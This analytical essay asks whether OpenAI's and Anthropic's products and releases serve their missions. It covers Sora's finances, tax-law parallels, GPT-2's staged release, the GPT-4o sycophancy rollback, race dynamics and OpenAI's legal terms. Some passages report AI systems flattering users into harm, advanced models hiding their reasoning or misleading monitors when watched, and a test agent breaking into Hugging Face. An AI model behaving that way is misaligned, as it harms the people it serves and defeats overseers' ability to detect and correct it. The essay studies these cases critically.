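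That was six days before the app's first users could have looked back on six months of use. OpenAI has never published results from Altman's test or from the "periodic checks" on users' mood and wellbeing that he also promised. The blogger Reece (2026) quoted the promise when the app closed and approved of the company for "not dragging it out". But OpenAI gave a different reason for closing it. According to Business Today (2026), Altman said the company had to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, adds that Altman preferred closing the app to giving it the addictive features that would have made it profitable. If so, he kept to the spirit of his promise. Whether most users were better off for using Sora is still unknown, at least outside OpenAI.

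### What the funding argument needs

For a product to serve the mission by earning money, several things have to be true:

- The product must make a surplus. A church fête that costs more than it takes has not helped to mend the roof.
- The surplus must reach work that advances the mission, rather than shareholders or the next social app.
- The developer must not have been able to get the same money in a less harmful way.

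The last condition follows from what a contribution is. If an investor would have supplied the money anyway, the product's revenue made little difference.

Sora almost certainly made no surplus. It cost $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month. OpenAI has not published Sora's revenue, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article on the closure, explains that most of it came from subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans, the cheaper of which cost $20 a month. If all 500,000 remaining users had paid for that plan solely to use Sora, they would have brought in $10 million a month, a third of the cost. In fact, many used the app free, and many subscribers must have been paying for ChatGPT.

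OpenAI released the Sora app before it had worked out how the app would make money. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, recorded the week after the launch, Altman said that many people were using Sora to make jokes for a handful of friends, and that no kind of advertising could pay for such use. He said people would have to pay for each video in some cases. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said OpenAI would need a very different way of charging from the ones it had been considering.

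Besides money, Sora used processors, which OpenAI was short of. A video takes far more processing power than a written answer. Altman told a16z that research almost always gets priority for processors, but that when a new feature "goes viral" research will "temporarily sacrifice" some. A popular Sora could therefore slow down the research it was supposed to pay for. The effect was probably small, because OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, or $53 million a day, and Sora cost roughly 2% as much. An app that small was unlikely to delay AGI much or to pay for much of it.

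The best financial case for Sora rests on Disney's planned investment in OpenAI rather than on users' payments. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion and to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos, but Axios reports that the deal ended when Sora did and no money changed hands. At $1 million a day, the app would have cost about $175 million between its launch and the announcement of its closure, so if Disney had paid, OpenAI could have said that Sora attracted more than five times what it cost. Even that comparison would have been generous, because an investor expects a return and Disney presumably expected the app to keep running.

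OpenAI had other sources of money too. In the week it closed Sora, it raised an additional $10 billion from investors, bringing its latest funding round to more than $120 billion, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*. If Sora's last 500,000 users had each paid $20 a month, they would have needed more than eighty years to pay OpenAI $10 billion.

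The harm is harder to quantify. Celebrities' estates had complained about unauthorised videos. Field also quotes Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, as saying that six months of Sora had "normalized" being unsure whether a video was real, or whether it was a joke or footage of a war. He expected this to last "even if the app is gone". Other companies make video generators too, so Sora didn't cause all of this. But a funding argument has to weigh the money a product brings in against the harm it does, and in this case there was no money.

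A defender could say that this is hindsight. Altman used to invest in start-ups, and he told Stratechery that OpenAI is in a sense "betting on a series of startups", all of them inside the company. Most start-ups fail, and an investor who backs ten isn't foolish because eight went bankrupt. ChatGPT did much better than Altman had expected. The argument is a fair defence of the decision to try, but anyone who uses it has to judge the bets together and count the harm done by all the failures as well as the profits of the one success. Venture capitalists can usually ignore such harm, because the losses from a failed start-up fall mostly on its investors.

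### Whether the app was evidence about AGI

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, drew a different conclusion from the Sora app. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, he reasoned that a company that believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy wouldn't be trying to "make a quick buck" from ads on fake videos, or considering erotica for adults. He concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars and found that its technology, though impressive, was not powerful enough to transform the world all at once.

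Altman had already answered a similar objection in the a16z interview. He conceded that Sora "does not look like it's AGI-relevant" on the surface, but bet that world models (AI systems that learn how objects and scenes behave) would matter more to AGI than people think. He added that people had once said the same about ChatGPT, but that it had helped OpenAI build better models. He also thought there should be "some fun and joy and delight along the way", and said the app would get only a small part of OpenAI's computing power.

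Newport's inference depends on how a company that expected AGI soon would behave. It might well avoid distractions. But if it also thought computing power was the main obstacle, it would want money quickly and might try several ways of getting it. A company could have released Sora whether or not it expected AGI soon, so the release alone is weak evidence about what OpenAI believed.

The closure is better evidence. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman said OpenAI had realised a few times that something important was "about to work so well" that it had to stop other projects. He said he had not expected to be at that point three or six months earlier. Brockman was more specific in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz's interview about the change of strategy. He said OpenAI now had "line of sight" to AGI through its text models,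 that it lacked the computing power even for its two highest priorities, and that the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree".

When OpenAI's leaders came to think that AGI was close, they dropped Sora, their video app, as Newport's reasoning would predict. He was probably right that Sora revealed something about their expectations in October 2025. His view of the technology has held up much less well, since a year later OpenAI's models were proving famous conjectures and Brockman was telling reporters that AGI had arrived.

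Brockman's remark also weakens Altman's claim about world models. OpenAI is continuing the Sora research for use in robotics, without the app. The research may yet help to produce AGI, but the company evidently doesn't think it needs the app for that. OpenAI also developed AI "that can do science" without profits from Sora, which never made any. It released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture about six months after Sora closed.

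### The developers' accounts

A single failed app is a poor guide to whether products in general pay for the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic both have much bigger businesses, and details of their finances became public in 2026. In June, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown. Anthropic filed its figures in October, when it applied to sell shares, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) summarises them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the quarter that Anthropic added in November.

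| | Revenue | Operating costs, including research | Operating loss | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | $12.5bn | $8.8bn | 30 cents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | $20.9bn | 38 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $3.3bn | $2.1bn | 36 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | $0.7bn | 96 cents |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.6bn | $0.6bn | 97 cents |

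These are operating figures, which leave out some large accounting charges. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion reflected the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. OpenAI's net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, also includes charges connected with its restructuring. These charges matter to shareholders, but the companies didn't have to pay them out of their research budgets.

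OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, and its operating loss was $1.7 billion more than that. Its revenue did not cover even its non-research costs, so investors, rather than its products as a whole, paid for its research that year.

This is a harsh way to read the accounts. OpenAI's other costs include $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, which may win customers who pay for years. Without that spending, revenue would have exceeded the rest of these costs by about $4 billion, or a fifth of the research budget. OpenAI also spends money serving people who use ChatGPT for free. If spreading the benefits of AI is part of the mission, as OpenAI says, some of the loss is better described as spending on the mission than as a failure to fund it.

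Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the condition. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, so its revenue covered all its operating costs, including research. Over the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, mainly because of $5 billion in short-term contracts for computing power. Revenue from Claude still covers most of Anthropic's costs, which Sora's revenue never did for OpenAI.

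Revenue also helps indirectly, because people are more willing to invest in a company whose sales have more than tripled in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Even a product that loses money can help pay for research if it persuades investors that they will get their money back later. This version of the argument is very hard to test, because any product that attracts attention might have impressed an investor. By the time OpenAI closed Sora, the company seems to have thought that investors would like it better without the app. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* describes power-hungry, unprofitable products as the obvious ones to cut before a sale of shares, and notes that closing Sora removed a category of legal risk.

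### Whether the money reaches the mission

Even a real surplus serves the mission only if it is spent on the right things. OpenAI's $19.2 billion for research and development is a single total that covers whatever the company counts as research, from preventing deception to making ChatGPT better at shopping. More than half of it, $10.6 billion, went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. That supports Achiam's claim that computing power is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much of that power reached OpenAI's safety teams, one of which reportedly got far less than the company had promised.

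OpenAI would say that building AGI is itself work for the mission, so its whole budget counts. Anthropic could say something similar about advanced AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. People who agree about how Anthropic spends its money can still disagree about whether that spending serves the mission. Those who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals will be glad that Claude pays for this work, while those who think the whole field is moving too fast will think that more money makes the problem worse.

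The need for money is also somewhat circular. Asked who would pay for OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, Altman told Stratechery, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it". But OpenAI needs much of that computing power to run the products that bring in the revenue. If most of a product's earnings go to the processors and electricity needed to run it, a developer that says the product pays for research should count only what is left over.

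How much a developer needs more money also matters. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. On those figures, a small product that brought in another $100 million would hardly change what Anthropic's researchers can do this year. But Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion on computing power, and its cash would cover only about 15% of that. Anthropic therefore needs a large business, but it could do without almost any single small product, which is usually what people argue about.

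Anthropic estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it found to be violating its usage policies. On revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months, that would be around $2 billion. Some of the violations may have been trivial, and the company says it found out only afterwards. Still, few people would credit that $2 billion to the mission just because Anthropic spent it on research, which suggests that most people care where the money came from as well as how it was spent.

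### The macaroni company

American charities have made the funding argument for at least a century, and for a time the law fully accepted it. In *Trinidad v. Sagrada Orden* (1924), the Supreme Court considered a Catholic order in the Philippines, which the United States then governed. The order lived mainly on rents, dividends and interest, but also made a little money by supplying wine, chocolate and other goods to its own churches and schools. The tax collector argued that this made it partly a business. The Court disagreed. It read the statute as making "the destination the ultimate test of exemption", so profits used for religion were exempt even if they came from selling goods.

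In 1947 supporters of New York University's law school arranged to buy C. F. Mueller, one of the country's largest macaroni makers, and run it for the school's benefit. The company then claimed that its profits were exempt from tax because they went to the school. Competitors objected, and one congressman warned that universities would end up making all of America's noodles. In 1950 Congress began taxing charities on business income unrelated to their purposes, and ended the exemption for companies that qualified as charitable only because they gave their profits to a charity. A federal appeals court ruled in Mueller's favour the following year, but only under the old law. Charities still pay no tax on most of their dividends and interest, so the tax treatment of investment income still depends on where the money goes.

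Under the present rule, in section 513 of the tax code, a charity's business is unrelated if running it is not "substantially related" to the charity's purpose, "aside from the need of such organization for income or funds". Under the same section, putting the profits to good use doesn't make the business related either. The Treasury's regulations require the activity to "contribute importantly" to the purpose in some other way.

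The comparison is limited because OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies are taxable businesses, and section 513 does not govern their products. Even a charity may generally run an unrelated business on the side if it pays tax on the profit, though it can lose its exemption if the business comes to dominate its activities. Congress was also concerned mainly with unfair competition from untaxed companies, not with whether a business advanced a charity's mission. Mueller's macaroni business did, in a sense, advance legal education, because the law school sold the company in the 1970s for $115 million, far more than it had paid, and students benefited from the money.

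The rule is still useful because it distinguishes funding a mission from serving it directly, which people often confuse. The law school could truthfully say that macaroni paid for its mission, but not that making macaroni was its mission. Nor would funding scholarships have excused putting sawdust in the macaroni. Similarly, a developer may say that a product pays for its work on AGI and show the accounts as evidence. To claim that the product itself serves the mission, it needs a reason that would still hold if the product earned nothing.

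Tax law also judges a charity's activities one at a time. Under Section 513, a business that is part of a larger enterprise still counts as a business. In *United States v. American College of Physicians* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a medical journal that carried drug advertisements. The journal served the college's purpose of educating doctors, but the court held that the college had to pay tax on its advertising profits because it had not chosen or arranged the advertisements to educate anyone. The case is clearly relevant to advertising in ChatGPT. It also suggests that judging the parts of a programme separately is practical, since tax officials have done so for decades.

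One of the Treasury's examples fits OpenAI's Sora well. A research organisation with an experimental dairy herd may sell the milk without paying tax, because the herd produces milk whether or not the organisation sells it. If the organisation turns the milk into ice cream and pastries, it is running an unrelated business, unless making them also contributes importantly to its research. OpenAI's video model came out of its research, so charging people to use it would be rather like selling the milk. Running a social network with a feed, invitations and Disney characters seems closer to making ice cream and pastries.

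Under the regulations, if a charity runs a related activity on a larger scale than its purpose reasonably requires, the income from the excess counts as unrelated. OpenAI might have needed a few thousand users to learn how people misuse realistic video, but it would be harder to explain why it needed a million.

ChatGPT would do better under such a rule. If it helps people understand an illness or a lease, that benefit doesn't depend on the subscription fee, though someone who reads OpenAI's mission literally will reply that it isn't a benefit of AGI. Apart from money, Altman's reasons for Sora are that it is fun, that it supports research on world models, which is continuing without the app, and that he believes the world needed to find out "where video is going very quickly". Fun is a weak reason because many companies provide it. The claim that people are safer for having met a technology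 early is much more serious, and it doesn't depend on whether the app made money.

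## Whether releases teach safety lessons or speed up a race

An early release could make people safer by teaching the public to be wary of the technology and by showing the developer how it goes wrong. OpenAI appeals to both benefits when it defends iterative deployment. For the second, the developer must watch how people use the system, find failures that its own tests missed, correct them, and apply what it has learned to the next, stronger system. If any of these steps fails, the product may still be good, but releasing it hasn't helped to make AGI safe in this way.

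OpenAI has published enough to check most of these steps for two of its releases, GPT-2 in 2019 and the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. It released only the smallest at first because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did over the next nine months. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain used three of the versions to continue a *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they found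 them credible.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | How often readers found its news stories credible |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 66% |
| August | 774 million | About 75% |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% |

Readers rated the two largest versions about as highly as real *Times* articles. In a second study, Kreps and McCain stopped picking the best results by hand, since a propagandist who wanted thousands of articles wouldn't do that. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters then made less difference than the previous increase in size. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. These findings suggest that once the 774-million-parameter version was out, releasing the 1.5-billion-parameter version would add little to the danger of fake news.

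Other results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect the ideology of each. Retraining also made the output much harder for an existing detector to spot. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% of the time about text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A more elaborate detector was right about 95% of the time for the largest version.

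OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

Most of them worked for OpenAI, so they were partly evaluating their own work, but OpenAI did study the smaller versions before deciding about the larger ones, as the learning argument requires. Much of the learning, however, didn't depend on a public release. OpenAI gave its partners the model under a legal agreement or let them use the larger versions through a secure connection. The public releases mainly showed what people did with GPT-2 on their own, such as completing code and correcting grammar.

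A developer also cannot always choose how long each stage lasts. Students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, but twelve days later someone leaked the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

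### Whether a harmless outcome shows that the caution was wrong

Altman is probably right that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced. The largest version has been public for seven years, so the nine-month delay can hardly explain why it has been harmless.

Whether OpenAI was wrong to delay the full release of GPT-2 depends on what it knew in February 2019. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it saw a 5% chance of 1,000 units of harm, and that going slowly would halve that harm. The delay would then prevent an expected 5% × 1,000 × ½, or 25 units. If people lost less than that by waiting, the delay was the right decision, even though it would look unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20.

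A harmless outcome is still a good reason to worry less about models like GPT-2, but a much weaker reason to worry less about far more capable ones. If a developer releases increasingly capable systems and becomes a little less cautious after each harmless one, it will be least cautious when it releases the first dangerous one.

With GPT-2, OpenAI already had the largest version and held it back while it studied the smaller ones. Iterative deployment grew out of this episode, but Altman's principles, which tell the company to deploy systems "iteratively" and learn from their use, don't require it to finish learning from one system before it releases the next. Altman expects some pauses but doesn't say how anyone would recognise when to make one.

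### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users. Late in training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

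OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

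OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI also wrote there that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality "to reflect our mission", so by the company's own account, a product far short of AGI had failed to do what the mission called for.

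After releasing the update, OpenAI found the failure and corrected it quickly. But it had already watched people use the model in the trial and had drawn the wrong conclusion. Flattery pleases the people it harms, so a company that relies on users' approval will tend to miss the problem. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to check it. The best warning came from a few employees who had spent time talking to the model before anyone else could.

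Wide release can reveal harms that are too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose that a flattering model seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would probably show no cases. A release to 500 million would give the developer plenty of evidence, but only by seriously harming 5,000 people.

OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier. Laboratory tests would not have revealed this, but OpenAI didn't need to release the faulty update to learn it, because people were already asking the earlier version for such advice.

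OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates. Some of this has reached later models. The safety report on the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, released sixteen months after the rollback, lists mental health among its safety evaluations and includes, for the first time, tests of how the model treats users under 18.

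Lawsuits suggest that the rollback may have dealt with only part of the problem. In November 2025, lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to a Japanese record of corporate incidents, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, the lawsuits allege that the company released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the complaints. The April 2025 rollback only returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and if the allegation is true, OpenAI had been warned about the model before first releasing it in May 2024.

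More cases followed. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports a claim that the chatbot encouraged the manic thinking of a man with bipolar disorder. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) covers a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, which puts chatbot flattery before a jury. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over several alleged violations (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits that week.

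These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. But they describe a kind of harm that OpenAI's approval figures could not show, and OpenAI presumably learned about some of it from the families' lawyers. A developer that defends a release by what it will learn needs a way to hear from people the release leaves worse off, including those who never use the feedback buttons.

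### How a release can hasten rivals

A release that helps its users can still set back the mission if it makes other developers hurry. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding back Claude. By the end of March 2023, Google had opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public, and Anthropic had released Claude.

Nobody can say how much of this hurry ChatGPT caused, since Google had been developing chatbots for years and would probably have released one eventually. Anthropic's restraint is easier to assess, because it could last only as long as other developers also held back. Suppose one developer could release a chatbot in January and its nearest rival in June. The first developer's decision can change when chatbots arrive by at most five months. If the gap is only two weeks, waiting achieves very little, and the developer can truthfully say that somebody else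 would have gone first. When every developer reasons this way, they may all release earlier than any of them would like.

Besides bringing a date forward, a release can reveal demand. ChatGPT showed investors and rivals that millions of people wanted a chatbot, which they could never have learned from a model in a laboratory. The argument that releases teach safety lessons usually leaves out that competitors learn from them too, and may conclude that they should spend more and go faster.

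Competition can also undo the effect of one developer's refusal. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused its demands on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought the deal left wide room for military use. Many people in the AI race would apparently prefer a slower one, but in September an AI researcher told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building partly from fear of "less responsible" competitors.

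### Products that speed up AI research

Coding agents are a harder case than chatbots because they are both useful products and tools for building AI. In 2026 METR spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the main reason was probably AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

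METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

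Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that in an ordinary year better ideas and extra computing power each add one unit of progress. To double the total to four units with the same extra computing power, ideas must supply three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. But testing ideas also takes computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

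Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, twelvefold, from using internal models. Both figures are shaky, since the model behind Cotra's is very simple and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, and some of his colleagues dispute even that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer as before but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

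It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic should not have released its coding products. But METR's evidence is mostly about models that Anthropic uses itself, and it could use them without selling them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was relying heavily on an unreleased model for coding and for generating data, and had no plan to release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration shows clearly only when one counts such internal models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

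Selling a coding agent can still speed up the field, because it brings in money for computing power and gives other AI developers access to the agent. METR's assessment doesn't measure either effect. A critic can use the assessment to show that AI speeds up AI research, but needs further evidence to blame a particular release.

Whatever its cause, the acceleration weakens the argument that releases teach safety lessons. At twice the pace, a nine-month staged release like GPT-2's would span as much progress as eighteen months did before.

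### Releasing a model or keeping it internal

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Some also feared that executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

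The most advanced models reportedly sometimes hide their reasoning or give their monitors a false account of it. If so, developers will learn less from observing models in use. Anyone who reads a chatbot's conversations can see when it flatters people, but a model that behaves well because it has detected the monitoring might pass through every stage of that learning process without revealing the failure that matters most.

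OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses models itself. That answer is correct, though it is convenient for a company that sells access to its models. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in one of OpenAI's own tests, and the models speeding up Anthropic's research are internal ones. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the developer could still lose control of it. Anthropic added that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

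Anyone, including Altman, could cite the words "benefits all of humanity" to defend either releasing OpenAI's strongest model or withholding it. A model that only a company's employees can use doesn't benefit everyone directly, and it gives those employees an advantage over everybody else. Altman says he wants to prevent that kind of concentration of power. But a model that nobody can control could harm all of humanity, and Altman can also imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

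The hardest choice to reconcile with those words is to keep a model internal, use it to build the next one, and tell the public little about it, because people outside would get neither the benefits nor a chance to prepare. Anthropic did describe its unreleased model in its August risk report, but METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

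Developers can choose options between full release and secrecy. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), which is close to what it did for its research partners in 2019. But testers chosen by the developer may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

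METR's visit to Anthropic was a step in this direction, but it took place at the company's invitation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, even a published safety lesson can speed up the race. A board with its own right to see the evidence could act on the lesson without sharing it with Anthropic's rivals.

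## Which release decisions the law ties to the mission

Whether the law ties a release to the mission depends mostly on the kind of decision being made. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is a little like a release board, can stop a release, and its members must decide by the mission alone. Its chair has a right to the safety information that the company's directors receive. Most other decisions about OpenAI's products fall under a looser rule, in which the mission is one of several considerations.

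### How a purpose becomes a duty

A charity for the blind can't switch to rescuing donkeys, because its directors owe legal duties to its purpose and hold its money for that purpose. A baker who says he bakes to make the village happy has no such duty and can give up baking next week.

A business has shareholders who will complain if the directors neglect those duties, but a charity has none, and its beneficiaries may be too many or too vague a group to go to court. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the state's attorney general enforces its directors' duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is elected by Delaware's voters but represents people everywhere, who generally can't sue over the mission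 themselves. California's attorney general has a similar role because he supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

For years these duties covered much of OpenAI's business. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit used to control the management of the business, and profit came second to the mission throughout. In principle, the mission took priority in decisions about prices and advertisements as well as dangerous models. The October 2025 restructuring ended that arrangement by turning the business into a PBC.

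### Balancing in a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the interests of shareholders, the people the company affects and the public benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors who get the balance wrong are still protected if their decision was informed, they had no personal interest in it, and it was not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

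Suppose OpenAI's directors expect a video app to earn $500 million but make public life slightly nastier. It would probably be lawful either to release the app for the money or to withhold it for the public's sake. The rule therefore gives critics little help in challenging a particular product, though it helps a company that wants to be careful, because shareholders who would have preferred the $500 million will find it hard to win a case.

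Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for failing to balance the interests the law requires them to weigh. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. If OpenAI were listed at that value, the threshold would fall to $2 million. Someone injured by a chatbot can still sue under ordinary law, but not for a failure to balance, because the directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The nonprofit holds more than enough shares to sue, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

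A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. It doesn't have to share the report with anyone else unless its own rules require it.

If OpenAI had become an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC), its mission would have had little legal effect on any release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on terms beyond those of an ordinary PBC before they agreed not to object to the restructuring.

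### The terms of October 2025

The agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) has 28 numbered terms, and Delaware's conditions closely match the important ones. Six matter most for judging products:

| Term | What OpenAI agreed | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's | The two boards can't apply different purposes |
| 4 | The company publishes the Charter, with the principles it will use to carry out the mission | Critics can cite the Charter as well as the mission |
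| 8 | On safety and security issues, directors consider only the mission | Shareholders' profits can't count |
| 9 | The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | The company can't overrule the committee |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even where risk thresholds would permit it | Passing the safety framework may not be enough |
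| 17 | The company reports publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission | The public gets an account of the programme, though not necessarily of each product |

OpenAI can't easily reword the mission to suit a product. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. OpenAI can rewrite its safety frameworks itself. So although the mission is vague, a critic who fears that the company will change its standards to suit itself has good reason to care about it.

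The Charter has weaker legal protection. Not For Private Gain welcomed its inclusion but pointed out that the pledge to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, which it isn't. If OpenAI left the Charter on its website and ignored it, the attorney general could argue that the company was not using those principles as it had agreed, but that would be harder to prove than a change to the mission without notice.

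California's agreement names a court in San Francisco to settle disputes. It is a contract between the attorney general and OpenAI, so a user who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general but can't enforce it herself.

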